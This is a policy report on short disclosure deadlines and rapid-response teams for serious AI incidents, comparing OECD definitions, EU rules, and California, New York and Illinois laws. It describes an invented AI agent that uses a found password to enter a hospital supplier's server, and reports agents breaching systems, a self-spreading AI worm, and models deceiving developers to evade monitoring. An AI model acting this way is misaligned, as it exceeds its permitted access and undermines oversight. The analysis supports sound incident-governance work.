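# Rapid-Response Teams and 24-to-72-Hour Disclosure Deadlines for Serious AI Incidents

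## What disclosure windows and response teams are

A disclosure window is the time a rule gives a company to report an incident to an authority, usually counted from the incident's discovery. For serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), some proposals would set this window at 24 to 72 hours. A rapid-response team is a group of people on call, with access and authority agreed in advance, who help contain and investigate an incident within hours or days. The team depends on disclosure because it cannot help with an incident that nobody has reported, and the authority needs people it can send whenever a report arrives.

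### From the event to the public account

In an invented example, a developer is testing an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The agent's task is to repair a program on a test machine. On Tuesday at 2 a.m. it finds a password in an old file and, without being told to, uses it to log in to a server at a company that makes software for hospitals. On Friday at 9 a.m. an engineer notices unexplained traffic in the logs, and by 5 p.m. the security staff believe the agent caused it. They shut the agent down and spend the weekend working out what it accessed. On Monday at 11 a.m. a committee classes the event as serious, and at 3 p.m. the developer calls the national authority. Three weeks later the developer publishes an account of the event.

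The incident occurs on Tuesday, is detected on Friday, is reported on Monday and is made public three weeks later. A disclosure window limits only the time between detection and notification. It does not shorten the three days in which the agent had a working login and nobody knew, or require the developer to tell the public anything.

The days before anyone notices an incident can be the larger problem. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed session with 36 experts in London in December 2025, AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Companies' automated monitoring also misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of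 the incidents. Many of those incidents were presumably ordinary service failures, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often a misbehaving agent would go unnoticed.

### Who hears, and how much

In the example, other parties besides the authority have a reason to know. The hospital supplier needs to change a password. Other developers may be running agents that behave the same way, and the server may be in another country, whose government will want to know. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as separate practices. This voluntary guidance comes from the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which now use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. Notification is usually confidential,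 so a company can describe an unrepaired weakness that it would be reckless to publish.

Information sharing among developers is a separate activity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body of AI developers, describes it as continuous and running in many directions. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority within a set time after a qualifying event. The Forum advises governments to avoid designing sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. Companies would presumably share less if sharing could trigger those duties.

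A faster first report tends to be less accurate. The usual remedy is staged reporting, in which a short alert is followed by fuller reports at later deadlines. On Friday evening the developer in the example could name the agent, the server and the time of the login, and could guess at the rest. Sidhu and colleagues propose a first report with about that much detail. It would cover the system, how its operator was using it, the type and rough amount of harm, and the suspected causes. The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The European Commission's template likewise leaves the definitive root cause to the final report.

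The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That objection applies strongly to a rule that requires an explanation within 24 hours, but much less to one that requires only a telephone call in that time. With staged reporting, however, a loosely worded first form can lead to reports from which the authority learns very little unless somebody follows them up.

### Where the clock starts

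Different rules start the clock at different events, and the choice of event can matter more than the number of hours. The table applies four possible starting events to the invented case.

| Clock start | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | The call on Monday at 3 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence (Tuesday, 2 a.m.) | Wednesday, 2 a.m. | Friday, 2 a.m. | Late under both |
| First sign (Friday, 9 a.m.) | Saturday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 9 a.m. | Late under both |
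| Reasonable belief (Friday, 5 p.m.) | Saturday, 5 p.m. | Monday, 5 p.m. | In time under 72 hours only |
| Classification as serious (Monday, 11 a.m.) | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Thursday, 11 a.m. | In time under both |

Under a 24-hour rule that starts at classification, the developer has until Tuesday morning. That is 26 hours longer than under a 72-hour rule that starts at the first sign, which expires on Monday morning.

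Each starting point for the disclosure window has a drawback. If the window starts when the incident occurs, it can close before anyone knows about the incident; here the 72 hours ended seven hours before the engineer opened the logs. If it starts at the first sign of an incident, the authority will receive many false alarms. If it starts at classification, the company controls the timing, because a slow committee postpones the deadline. Starting at reasonable belief avoids the worst of these problems but leads to later arguments about when the belief became reasonable.

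*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a document the developer would have to prepare before releasing the system. This definition affects when the 24 hours begin, because the developer has discovered an incident only once it has noticed the event and recognized that it weakens a claim in the document. A company that interprets its own document generously would therefore start counting the 24 hours later.

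It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts as detection. Suppose the hospital supplier had written to the developer's support address on Wednesday, and nobody had read the message until Friday. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up channels for this sort of outside report, but having a channel does not settle whether an unread message counts as detection. The Commission's template asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that it formally defines none of them. Even a demand for immediate disclosure needs a starting event. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force declared in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that officials then began designing the process.

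### What counts as an incident

No clock starts unless the event falls within somebody's definition. Many frameworks build on the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

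- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the OECD paper behind that wording, set a higher bar for a serious incident. It must involve a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They leave each jurisdiction room to decide what is serious, and they allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. The word "irreversible" is hard to apply under a short deadline, because nobody can know on the first day whether a disruption will last.

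A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately from incidents, as AI hazards, which are events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts them as incidents. Laws also differ. The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents by harm that has happened, while California's law also covers one kind of deception by a model before any harm occurs.

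For the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and this weakens its operator's limits on it or people's ability to oversee it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action with planted text, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the definition excludes it.

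If the agent in the example had logged in to the supplier's server and then done nothing, the event would probably be a hazard under the OECD's wording, though a lawyer might count the intrusion itself as harm to property. Under the US guidance, it would very likely be a control incident. The meaning of "near miss" depends on the main term, so the OECD uses it for harm that almost happened and the US agencies use it for a loss of control that almost happened. Two governments could therefore each receive every near miss their rules cover and still have quite different records.

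The experts at The Future Society's session also disagreed about whether to count deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a deepfake generator that works as designed, and diffuse harms, such as job losses from automation. The OECD includes misuse. Diffuse harms matter less to the question of speed, since there is no sensible moment to start a 24-hour clock. For everything else, a broader definition catches more early warnings but overwhelms the authority with unimportant reports. The session recommended making reports of severe incidents compulsory and opening voluntary channels for near misses.

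### What a response team does

The Frontier Model Forum defines incident response as the coordinated work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time. Notifying an authority does not stop an agent, and the Forum cautions against assuming that reporting mandates can replace incident response. In cybersecurity, the team that does this work is called a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT.

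The work starts with triage. In the invented case, the team would ask whether the alarm is real, whether the agent is still active, and how many other machines run the same model. Containment means cancelling the stolen password, isolating the test machine and stopping the agent. Meanwhile, somebody must save the logs of what the agent did, and under what instructions, before routine processes overwrite them. The team also advises the supplier on what to check, the authority on whether other developers should look for the same behaviour, and the developer on when it can safely restart. One person usually coordinates this work. In a presentation on AI crisis response, Google described a lead who keeps the central store of information and a live record of the incident, runs the communication channels, alerts executives and organizes the tactical work.

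AI makes incidents harder to contain. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues that established response frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or with abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. Responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may switch off far more than they need to, which would cause a second incident for a hospital that relies on the system. They may also switch off too little. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which someone or something could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a copy elsewhere would remain after the shutdown. They also want developers to build ways to block or terminate an agent before an incident occurs. An outside team can use an off switch only if one exists and the developer gives the team access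 to it.

The Future Society's participants judged that many organizations have response plans that nobody has tested, and that staff may have forgotten their training or learned procedures that newer models have made obsolete. The stakes are higher in a loss-of-control event, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. If such an event crosses borders, no single company or state can manage the response alone, and *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* stresses that help must come while containment is still possible.

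### AI safety institutes and their network

The public bodies with the most relevant expertise are the AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Britain established its own, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Germany decided to create one in June 2026, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk among the open questions. The institutes generally cannot compel companies to cooperate. The British one cannot force a company to hand over a model and relies on goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Institutes that gained such powers might even lose their access, since companies let them in on the understanding that they do not enforce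 rules. Regulators often have the powers but lack the technical staff.

Institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding statement (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is accurate, since the network's first guidance document, presented in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and log the results. A government facing an AI emergency could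 find knowledgeable people through the network, but the network works on evaluation rather than emergency response.

### Where the evidence comes from

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether short disclosure windows and standing response teams would work. The first comes from cybersecurity, nuclear power, chemical weapons control and public health, which have long records of urgent reporting or of sending teams to emergencies. The second is the dates from real AI incidents, which show how long each step took. The third is research that tried out rules for escalation (passing an incident to a higher level) on test cases. The fourth is argument and expert judgment.

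Most of the record comes from the other fields because there has been little time to build one for AI. In 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an emerging term. Mature high-risk industries maintain systems for collecting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted one for AI, and outsiders have little to count when notices are confidential. In *Thought for the week* (2026), the lawyer Hengesbaugh writes that companies have tested their cyber response plans in drills and real attacks, but that few have updated them for AI. The existing resources listed in NIST's *AI Incident Management* also draw heavily on cybersecurity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 400 participants, announces future work that includes revising the agency's cyber response guide.

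NIST, NSA and CISA identify an important limit to borrowing from cybersecurity: a computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. A company that has lost customer data to an intruder at least knows what its own systems are for, but a developer whose agent has logged in to a stranger's server may not be able to explain the agent's behavior within 72 hours, or even a month.

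## The argument for reporting within 24 to 72 hours

Advocates of short disclosure windows accept that a developer will understand little about an incident after one day, but they argue that other people need to act before the developer understands it. Their reasons vary in strength, and several support prompt reporting in general better than any specific deadline.

### Why a developer should not wait

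Harm can spread faster than a single company can detect it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on a model each see some of the signs of an incident, but nobody sees them all. The developer in the earlier example can read its own agent's logs but cannot see what happened on the hospital supplier's server after the login.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a more alarming kind of spread. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and that this worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The demonstration supports the worry about speed. But the worm used models that run on local machines, so no developer would be watching it, and a reporting deadline that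 starts when a developer discovers an incident would not apply.

There is better evidence that different developers' systems have the same flaws. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. According to Matias and Zhang, developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They knew what to look for because they had learned of the first case. A confidential report to an authority helps other developers in this way only if the authority passes the warning on. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have voluntarily agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of how this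 agreement is used as unclear.

Evidence can also disappear before investigators learn what users asked for, what the agent did, and who changed its task or permissions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough of this information to reconstruct an incident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a proposal on an internet forum, would therefore devote the first six hours to saving evidence before anyone tries to interpret it. The risk of losing evidence is an argument for a duty to keep records, which a government could impose without requiring a report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. With such a duty in place, an early report would help save evidence only when it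 belongs to someone else, such as a cloud provider that deletes its logs after a few days and does not know that anyone needs them.

A government may also mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system running on an American company's machines logs in to a foreign server with a stolen password, the people who run the server can't tell from the traffic that no person ordered it. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed an AI incident alert system in talks with China, according to OffSeq's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). A domestic reporting deadline would help prevent such a mistake only if the authority told the other government and that government believed the message. It might not, since an attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident. Regularly sending notices about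 minor incidents might make them more credible in a serious one.

Finally, companies gain by waiting. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that everyone invests too little in coordinated responses to AI failures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs are concentrated. Similarly, a company that reports an incident pays for the lawyers and faces the bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. If it waits, the incident may turn out to be minor. Companies may also delay in good faith. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. The company later said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of first completing its internal investigation. A deadline would require companies to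 report on time whether they were waiting to protect themselves or to finish investigating.

Voluntary reporting is a weak substitute for compulsory reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents unrecorded and produced data that could not be compared. They recommend compulsory reports "in a timely manner", alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public. The Frontier Model Forum warns against hasty deadlines, but it also wants timely notification of the people who can act on the information. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly to report.

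*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that incident reporting can limit further harm, reveal weak controls and guide corrections, although it does not prevent the original hazard. Learning from an incident can usually wait two weeks, so the case for a deadline of 24 hours rather than 15 days rests largely on containing the harm and warning others who face the same danger, which sometimes cannot wait that long.

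### The national-security proposal of 2025

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, made a detailed case for a duty to report incidents within 24 hours in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025). He expected AI to soon pose threats on the scale of the worst accidents in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, which could kill thousands of people in a short time. He therefore uses the American incident rules in those three fields as templates for a three-phase AI regime.

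In the preparatory phase, before release, the developer writes its national security case, a chain of claims each supported by evidence. One claim might be that the system cannot help someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit software flaws. The evidence might be a trial in which novices did no better with the system than without it. If the developer later finds that the system is coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, that weakens the claim, so it is an incident even if the attack fails.

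Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's "could plausibly lead to" wording because he thinks staff can apply it faster. If staff discover that someone plans to use their system to flood a water plant's computers with traffic, they may have no water engineer on call to judge what could plausibly follow, but they can compare the event with a document they wrote months earlier.

He admits that the test rewards developers for making as few claims as possible. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would solve this problem, but deciding whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk would again take much the same judgment as applying the OECD's wording. He leaves open how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened.

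In the rapid-response phase, the developer makes its 24-hour report through a phone line or form monitored around the clock. The report covers the lead-up to the incident, its effects, and the developer's response. The agency then coordinates containment if necessary. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a developer that finds someone using its system to help make a bioweapon. The agency would bring together specialists in AI security, bioweapons and pandemics, a group the developer would struggle to assemble by itself.

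The last phase, "hardening defenses", begins once the immediate danger is over. The agency could demand documents and some access to the model's internals, look for the root cause, and require all relevant developers to make changes.

Ortega works through an invented case. A developer discovers that someone has used its system to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. It blocks the attacker's access, then calls the agency six hours after the discovery and shares what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet taken place, and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts an investigation and finds that the attacker used a new method to get past the filter guarding the model. It then requires developers to test their systems against that method.

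Fast reporting helps in this story because the developer finds the plot before the emails go out and the agency knows whom to call. If the developer had found it two weeks after the attack, a report within six hours of the discovery would have come too late to protect anyone at the grid company, though it might still have helped the next target.

The proposal also covers only publicly available systems, so it would exclude an agent on a developer's test machine, like the one in the hospital example. The events of 2026 make that gap look much more serious than it did when Ortega wrote. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

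### Where 24 and 72 hours come from

Ortega says that 24 hours balances the developer's need to understand an incident against the agency's need to contain it. That explains why the window shouldn't be an hour or a month, but not why it should be 24 hours. He supports the number by citing similar deadlines in other fields. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment, and airlines must report accidents immediately.

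His examples of containment span a much wider range. The United States closed its airspace within an hour of the first plane's impact on September 11, 2001. Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest to Chernobyl after 36 hours, and Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first SARS case in 2003. A report after 24 hours would have come too late to help close the airspace, but very early in Singapore's SARS outbreak.

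The combination of a 24-hour alert and a 72-hour assessment most likely comes from European cybersecurity law. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that the NIS2 directive requires important organizations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for makers of digital products. The European Union's data protection law also sets a 72-hour limit.

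The 24-hour alert lets the authority decide whether anyone needs to act immediately, and the 72-hour assessment helps it decide how large the response should be. In the hospital example, the security staff could have named the agent and the server within the first day. By Monday evening, after a weekend of work, they could have said what the agent accessed and whether other copies might do the same. If only one report were required, the authority would have to either do without the later findings or wait two more days for the early ones.

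This reasoning justifies two stages, but it would work about as well with 12 and 96 hours. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, suggests deadlines that run from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The exact numbers are conventions, but following an existing convention has some value because a company that already has staff and forms for a 72-hour cyber deadline can reuse them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the data protection law combines its 72-hour deadline with a named authority and fines for failing to notify. A government that copied only the deadline would leave out these other parts, which are harder to set up.

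### What a day of delay costs: an illustrative calculation

Deriving a deadline would require an estimate of how much harm each day of delay causes. As a hypothetical example, suppose the number of affected systems grows steadily, doubling every *d* days, and stops growing once the authority learns of the incident. A delay of *t* days then multiplies the number by 2^(*t*/*d*).

| Time from detection to notification | Doubling every day | Doubling every ten days |
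| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | × 2 | × 1.07 |
| 3 days | × 8 | × 1.23 |
| 15 days | × 32,768 | × 2.83 |

If the number of affected systems doubles daily, 16,384 times as many will be affected by a 15-day deadline as by a one-day deadline. If it doubles every ten days, the ratio is about 2.6. Between 24 and 72 hours, the number quadruples in the faster incident and grows by about 15% in the slower one.

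Now suppose nobody notices the incident for 60 days. Cutting the reporting window from 15 days to one then shortens the time between occurrence and notification from 75 days to 61, or by 19%. Monitoring that caught the incident two weeks sooner would save just as much time.

How much harm is prevented by saving those 14 days depends on how the harm grows. If an agent copies the same number of records every day, a 19% shorter window reduces the harm by 19%. If the number of affected systems starts at one and doubles every ten days, it reaches about 181 after 75 days and 69 after 61. The shorter window then prevents 62% of the cases, because most of the growth comes at the end. If the agent did all its damage on the first day, the shorter window prevents none of it.

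An incident cannot keep doubling daily through a 60-day detection delay. One affected system would become more than a billion billion, far more than exist. Anything that spreads so fast runs out of targets or becomes obvious within weeks. Very short reporting windows therefore help most with incidents that developers notice early, while they are still growing quickly.

The example also generously assumes that the authority can stop the spread at once and that the developer cannot. If the developer ends the incident by switching off its agent on the first evening, containment does not depend on the reporting window. If the authority needs another week to find people who can help, the number of systems in the daily-doubling column grows by a further factor of 128 in that time. If the authority cannot help at all, a faster report only informs it sooner. A 24-hour deadline is therefore worth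 much more when there is a response team to act on the report.

### Errors, distraction and too many reports

Critics object that reports made after one day will often be wrong. Advocates agree, but reply that staged reporting allows for this. OpenAI's regret over the Australian case supports the advocates.

Some early errors do cause harm, though. If a developer mistakenly reports that its agent has reached a hospital's systems, the authority may advise the hospital to disconnect them, which would harm patients needlessly. Staged reporting therefore needs a quick way to correct or withdraw a report. It also needs leniency for honest mistakes. Nearly every useful statement is uncertain on the first day, and without leniency a company's lawyers will remove every uncertain statement from the first report.

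A related complaint is that reporting distracts the people trying to contain the incident. Ortega's design partly addresses this. The developer and the agency each name a contact in advance, so that someone other than the engineers can make the call, and the form asks for facts the response lead needs anyway. This will work better at companies with large security departments. Follow-up questions from an authority that takes the incident seriously may be a bigger burden than the call itself, and a developer that reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union could receive four sets of them. A common form and an agreement that one authority will forward the report to the others would help more than extending the deadline by a few hours.

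The objection about volume is harder to answer. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that sweeping requirements would burden companies and lead to needless collection of information. He said disclosure mandates are well intended, but "sometimes they can backfire" and yield little of use. Thierer was responding to The Future Society's call for a national incident database, not to a 24-hour rule, but a short deadline strengthens his point. A company that has one day to decide and faces a penalty for staying silent will report anything doubtful. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where automated monitors already produce more alerts than people can comfortably check.

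Thierer instead proposes a narrower focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. This is fairly close to the advocates' position. The Future Society wants compulsory reports to cover deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Apollo Research also describes a "narrow corridor" between missed threats and unnecessary alarms. It says that a definition can be too complicated as well as too wide, since attackers keep working while staff interpret it.

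Thierer's criticism applies most strongly to GovAI's recommendation to make near misses reportable by law. Near misses are presumably far more common than disasters, and many will be trivial, but they are also the only warnings that arrive before anyone is hurt. A longer deadline for near misses would reduce the rush, though not the number of reports, and somebody would still have to decide within the first day whether an event was a near miss or the beginning of something worse. Thierer seems to be right about 24-hour deadlines specifically. They suit a short list of grave events, and extending them to every event that might be informative would probably make the important reports hard to find.

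### Leaks, lawsuits and safe harbors

A good incident report explains how something went wrong, which may help someone cause the same failure again. An agency that collects such reports therefore becomes an attractive target for spies and criminals. Developers also worry about their trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which examines how to report security incidents involving AI agents, observes that concern over exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the gap in verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

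The usual reply is to keep reports confidential, which requires practical arrangements. When OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, it emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. Setting up a secure channel and naming a recipient would have taken very little effort. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for court cases, and generally favors broad categories over narrative text. Using broad categories protects privacy, but responders need the narrative, so the version they receive in the first hours has to be more detailed than the version that goes into a database.

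The first report can also leave out most of what an attacker would want. To warn the hospital supplier, the authority needs to know which server the agent entered and when, but not the exact instructions that led the agent there. Secrecy also protects less than companies tend to think. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake-detection company, told Bloomberg Government that when firms hide a breach, the attackers are the only ones who know about it. This is true of weaknesses that criminals have already used, but not of a flaw that a developer finds in its own model before anybody else does. Reporting such a flaw creates a real risk that it will leak.

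Legal exposure gives companies their strongest reason to say little. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Thierer raised the same worry about litigation. The Future Society's director of US AI governance replied that reporting lowers the risk, because companies in court must show that they acted reasonably, and a company that reported incidents and learned from them has documents to prove it. That should reassure careful companies, but careless ones would be creating evidence against themselves, and the authority needs their reports most.

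Governments can respond with a safe harbor. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) defines this as a promise that information a company volunteers in good faith will not create legal or regulatory risk for it. A US memo of December 7, 2026 directs federal agencies to spend a year encouraging voluntary reports of cyber threats and to propose ways to reduce liability. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. The liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information had lapsed in January.

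The government had already changed its approach to AI developers. In October, the White House's AI task force had threatened them with unspecified consequences if they failed to report incidents. In November, task force officials advised agencies to limit liability for at least the next 12 months, arguing that older standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing critical information. This account comes from an anonymous official cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

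The December memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. If Congress made 24-hour reports compulsory, they might lose the protection, so a compulsory scheme would need its own safe harbor. Aviation rules show that reporting can be both compulsory and protected. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes European Union rules that require people to report aviation occurrences but treat them non-punitively and remove identifying details. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) adds that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

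Safe harbors can differ in how much they forgive. A narrow one would stop courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. A broad one would excuse the conduct that the report describes. It would bring in more reports, but in the hospital example it could leave the supplier with no claim against the developer whose agent broke into its server. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports is sensible because nobody knows how much protection companies need before they speak up. A pilot could also give more protection to a company that reported within a day than to one that waited until a journalist asked.

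### What reasoning cannot settle

The case for a short window depends on two empirical questions: how fast the harm from a typical serious incident is still growing when the developer notices it, and how soon an outside authority could do something useful that the developer could not do alone. If most incidents are over by the time anyone detects them, a 24-hour rule will mainly produce earlier paperwork, and the money would be better spent on monitoring. But if even a few are still spreading, a day could matter a great deal, and an average over all incidents would not reveal them.

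Advocates of a deadline predict that companies will send short, honest alerts if they have legal protection, while critics predict defensive forms from which the authority learns nothing. Both predictions are reasonable, and other industries have had such deadlines long enough to provide some evidence. Their experience can show whether companies report on time and whether agencies can handle the volume, but not how quickly a misbehaving AI agent causes harm.

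## What AI laws now require, and how fast

Several AI laws already set deadlines as short as the ones advocates want. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will each require a report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California, whose law took effect in January 2026, has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows 15 days. The European Union's deadlines run from two to 15 days, although some have little practical force yet. No US federal statute requires developers to report AI incidents.

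These deadlines will matter less than they appear to, because in the three states they usually apply only after a model has contributed to a death, an injury or enormous damage. A developer can therefore have a very alarming incident without having to report it to anyone.

### The texts compared

The state entries in the table below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the enacted bill. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text of the AI Act's reporting article. Developers of the most capable models can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

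| Rule | Trigger | Clock start | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider or deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Authorities must protect confidential information | Each member state sets its own |
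| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, including theft of its weights | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office | As above | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation |
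| New York | Critical safety incident | Determination, or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

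### The three state laws

New York and Illinois took their definition of a critical safety incident from California almost word for word. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
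- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

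The states differ mainly in how they set the reporting deadline. New York gives companies 72 hours from either "a determination" that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. The statute does not specify which starts the deadline if they happen at different times. A company will nearly always have reason to believe an incident has occurred before it formally determines that one has, so if the later moment counts, the reasonable-belief clause would almost never matter. A court would probably choose the earlier one. Illinois avoided the problem by keeping only the reasonable-belief standard.

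The 24-hour rule is narrow, and all three laws word it in nearly the same way. It applies when a developer finds that a critical safety incident creates an "imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring someone. The event must therefore already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and under three of the definition's four headings, that means someone has already been harmed. The developer must also decide which authority is the appropriate one to notify. It might be the local police, a federal agency or a health department, and the reporting sections do not require that authority to tell the state's AI office.

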